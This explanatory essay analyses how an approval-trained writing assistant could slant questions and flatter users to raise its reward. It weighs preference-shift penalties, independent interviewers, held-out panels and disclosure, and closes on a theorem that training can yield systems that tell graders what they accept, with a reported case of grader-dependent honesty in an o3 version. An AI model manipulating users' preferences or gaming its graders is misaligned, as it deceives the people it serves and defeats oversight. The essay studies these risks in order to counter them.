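A leading question causes two-thirds of the people who want blunt advice to say "flattering", so 80% of users give that answer but only half of them mean it. The assistant's best response is still to flatter them, which is worth 4.5 points on average, and to give blunt advice to the other 20%, for an overall average of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.8 points. If the assistant understands how the leading question affects people's answers, it will ask the neutral question, because the leading one destroys information it needs.

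Now suppose the assistant's designers programmed it to assume that people always mean what they say. It counts 9 points whenever it flatters someone who said "flattering". It therefore scores the leading question at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 points, though users still receive only 4.8. The assistant again has an incentive to steer answers, even though its only goal is to serve its users.

A perfectly consistent reasoner that believed everyone answered honestly would not foresee this advantage, because it would expect 40% of users to say "flattering" however it asked. But an assistant that learned by trial and error, or that used a separate, more accurate model to predict users' answers, would find that hints led to higher scores.

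The assistant's model of people can be imperfect. In this example, the hint sways 67% of the people who want blunt advice, but the assistant will still choose the neutral question if it assumes the figure is more than about 13%. It would have less room for error if flattery were worth more than 9 points. The assistant would also need to know how uncertain it should be about what people want, and Uesato and colleagues describe estimating uncertainty accurately as a major difficulty for neural networks.

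Even a correct model of how people answer is not enough to decide what to do if the hint changes what they want. If the people it sways come to value flattery as much as the others do, the leading question really produces 8.4 points, judged by their new values.

### Penalties on shifts in preference

A penalty can reduce a system's reward for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose one for systems that choose what to show people online, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new system. A company can then examine the likely shifts before releasing the system. A person who hasn't seen the material that might change her mind could also inspect the forecast.

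They then compare how much users would value the chosen output with how much they would have valued it under a baseline. Suppose that, after months of praise, the novelist values a flattering comment at 9 points, but would have valued it at 4 had the assistant not praised her. The 5-point difference is subtracted as a penalty, so the assistant's reward for the comment is only 4. A blunt comment that she would have valued at 6 in either case carries no penalty, so it earns a higher reward of 6.

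The crucial number is the 4, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences, but using them makes every later change suspect. The other is how her preferences would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. Showing random items is a reasonable stand-in for having no recommender, but a writing assistant that commented at random would be a poor guide to how a novelist develops without an assistant.

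In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. This ranking is partly a result of the design, because the penalised system was trained to do well on that measure. The experiment shows that a system can reduce such shifts and still engage simulated users, but it can't show that real users would be better off.

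The penalty is also the same for good and bad changes. If the assistant introduced the novelist to poetry, and she came to value a poem at 9 instead of 4, it would lose the same 5 points as it did for making her depend on praise. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. They describe the baseline as a set of changes they trust, and acknowledge that other changes may be harmless too. In later work on changing values, they compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count. Each rule either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, sometimes so cautious that doing nothing was the only acceptable choice.

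### Separating the interviewer from the service

A company can also give the two roles to different organisations. It could pay an outside research firm a fixed fee to ask users what kind of advice they want, and give the assistant only the results. The firm would earn the same whatever users answered, and the assistant couldn't slant the questions because it wouldn't ask them.

An interviewing firm that hopes for another contract may still avoid findings that its client would dislike. A regulator or a group of companies could reduce this pressure by choosing the interviewer and changing it regularly. Replacing the human interviewer with another company's AI model would not guarantee neutrality, since that model may also have been trained on people's approval. The assistant could still shape what users want between interviews.

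Another safeguard is to question some people whose answers never enter training. Proposals for counterfactual oracles include a technical version of this. Uesato and colleagues describe these oracles as systems that train only on outputs no human supervisor sees, so they receive no reward for outputs that could influence a supervisor.

A company could set aside a panel of users and use their ratings only to measure how well an ordinary assistant is doing, so the assistant would earn no reward for pleasing them. But it would treat them as it had learned to treat everyone else, so their answers could still reflect its influence. To measure that influence, the company would also need to question similar people who had not used the assistant. The comparison would show the average effect on a group, but not what any one person would have said without the assistant.

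The panel also stops being independent if the company uses it to choose what to release. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an assistant that are equally useful but differ in how well they win people over. If these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the version the panel rates highest will on average score about 0.37 points above the average version because of charm alone. No version was trained on the panel's answers, but the company has still selected for the ability to influence them. The company could evaluate the chosen version with a new panel to correct the estimate, but it would still have chosen that version for its charm.

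### Disclosing what each answer earns

A company could also keep the questioner's stake and disclose it. If its assistant averages a rating of 9 from users who ask for flattery and 6 from those who ask for blunt advice, the company could publish the three-point difference. Researchers and regulators would then know which answers to treat with suspicion.

They still could not calculate what users really want without knowing how each user responds to the stake, as with the tester's bonus. Disclosure also would not stop the company from selecting what users see. Telling users about the stake immediately before they answer could even create a demand effect by revealing which answer the company would prefer.

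The company could use the same figures to remove the assistant's stake in the answer. It could take each conversation's rating and subtract the average rating given by users who gave the same answer when the assistant asked a neutral question. A 9 from someone who asked for flattery would then count as zero, and so would a 6 from someone who asked for bluntness. Pushing people towards "flattering" would no longer raise the assistant's average score. But the company would have to update these averages as the assistant improved, and if it used the assistant's recent conversations to do so, the assistant's influence on users would affect the averages too.

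### Can training make a questioner honest?

Training the assistant to be honest about why it asks and how it will use the answer would be a simpler approach, but honesty is difficult to train. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which matches what the speaker considers most likely. Developers can usually observe what a system says but cannot read its beliefs, so a reward based only on its behaviour can't directly target whether it says what it believes.

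Rewarding accuracy can indirectly encourage honesty when someone can check the facts. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. An infallible video review checks every call afterwards, and a linesman earns a reward for each correct one. His best policy is to report whatever he thinks most likely, so the reward encourages honesty even though he will sometimes be wrong.

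This fails when the reviewer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any system that performs optimally by such a reviewer's standards will report what the reviewer would accept rather than what it believes. Training may fail even if the reviewer makes no mistakes during it. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of programs as working or faulty. One system learns to report whether a program works, and another learns to predict the engineer's verdict. Both give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only later, on a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one of two systems that perform equally well, it may produce either.

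The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and some training methods may happen to favour the honest system. Scoring rules would not solve the problem, because developers want a model that stays honest after training, when an answer may bring it no reward.

The argument concerns systems that answer questions about facts, but it extends naturally to systems that ask questions about values. Suppose the writing assistant tells the novelist, "I have no preference about which you choose." Judges can reward it for saying so and for asking questions that look neutral to them. One assistant might learn to ask without favouring either answer, while another might learn which questions the judges accept as neutral. If the judges caught every slanted question during training, both would earn the same reward. The difference would matter once the assistant found a way to steer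 people that the judges could not recognise. The late version of OpenAI's o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested gives some reason for concern, because its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

A company can therefore learn more about an assistant's impartiality by examining what the assistant gains from each answer than by training it to say that it is impartial. The company can also test how the assistant affects answers by randomly assigning users to its questions or to fixed ones written by someone else, then comparing their answers. Neither check reveals what the assistant believes. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out feedback based on a model's beliefs, and they hope that methods for reading its internal states will eventually let developers provide it.
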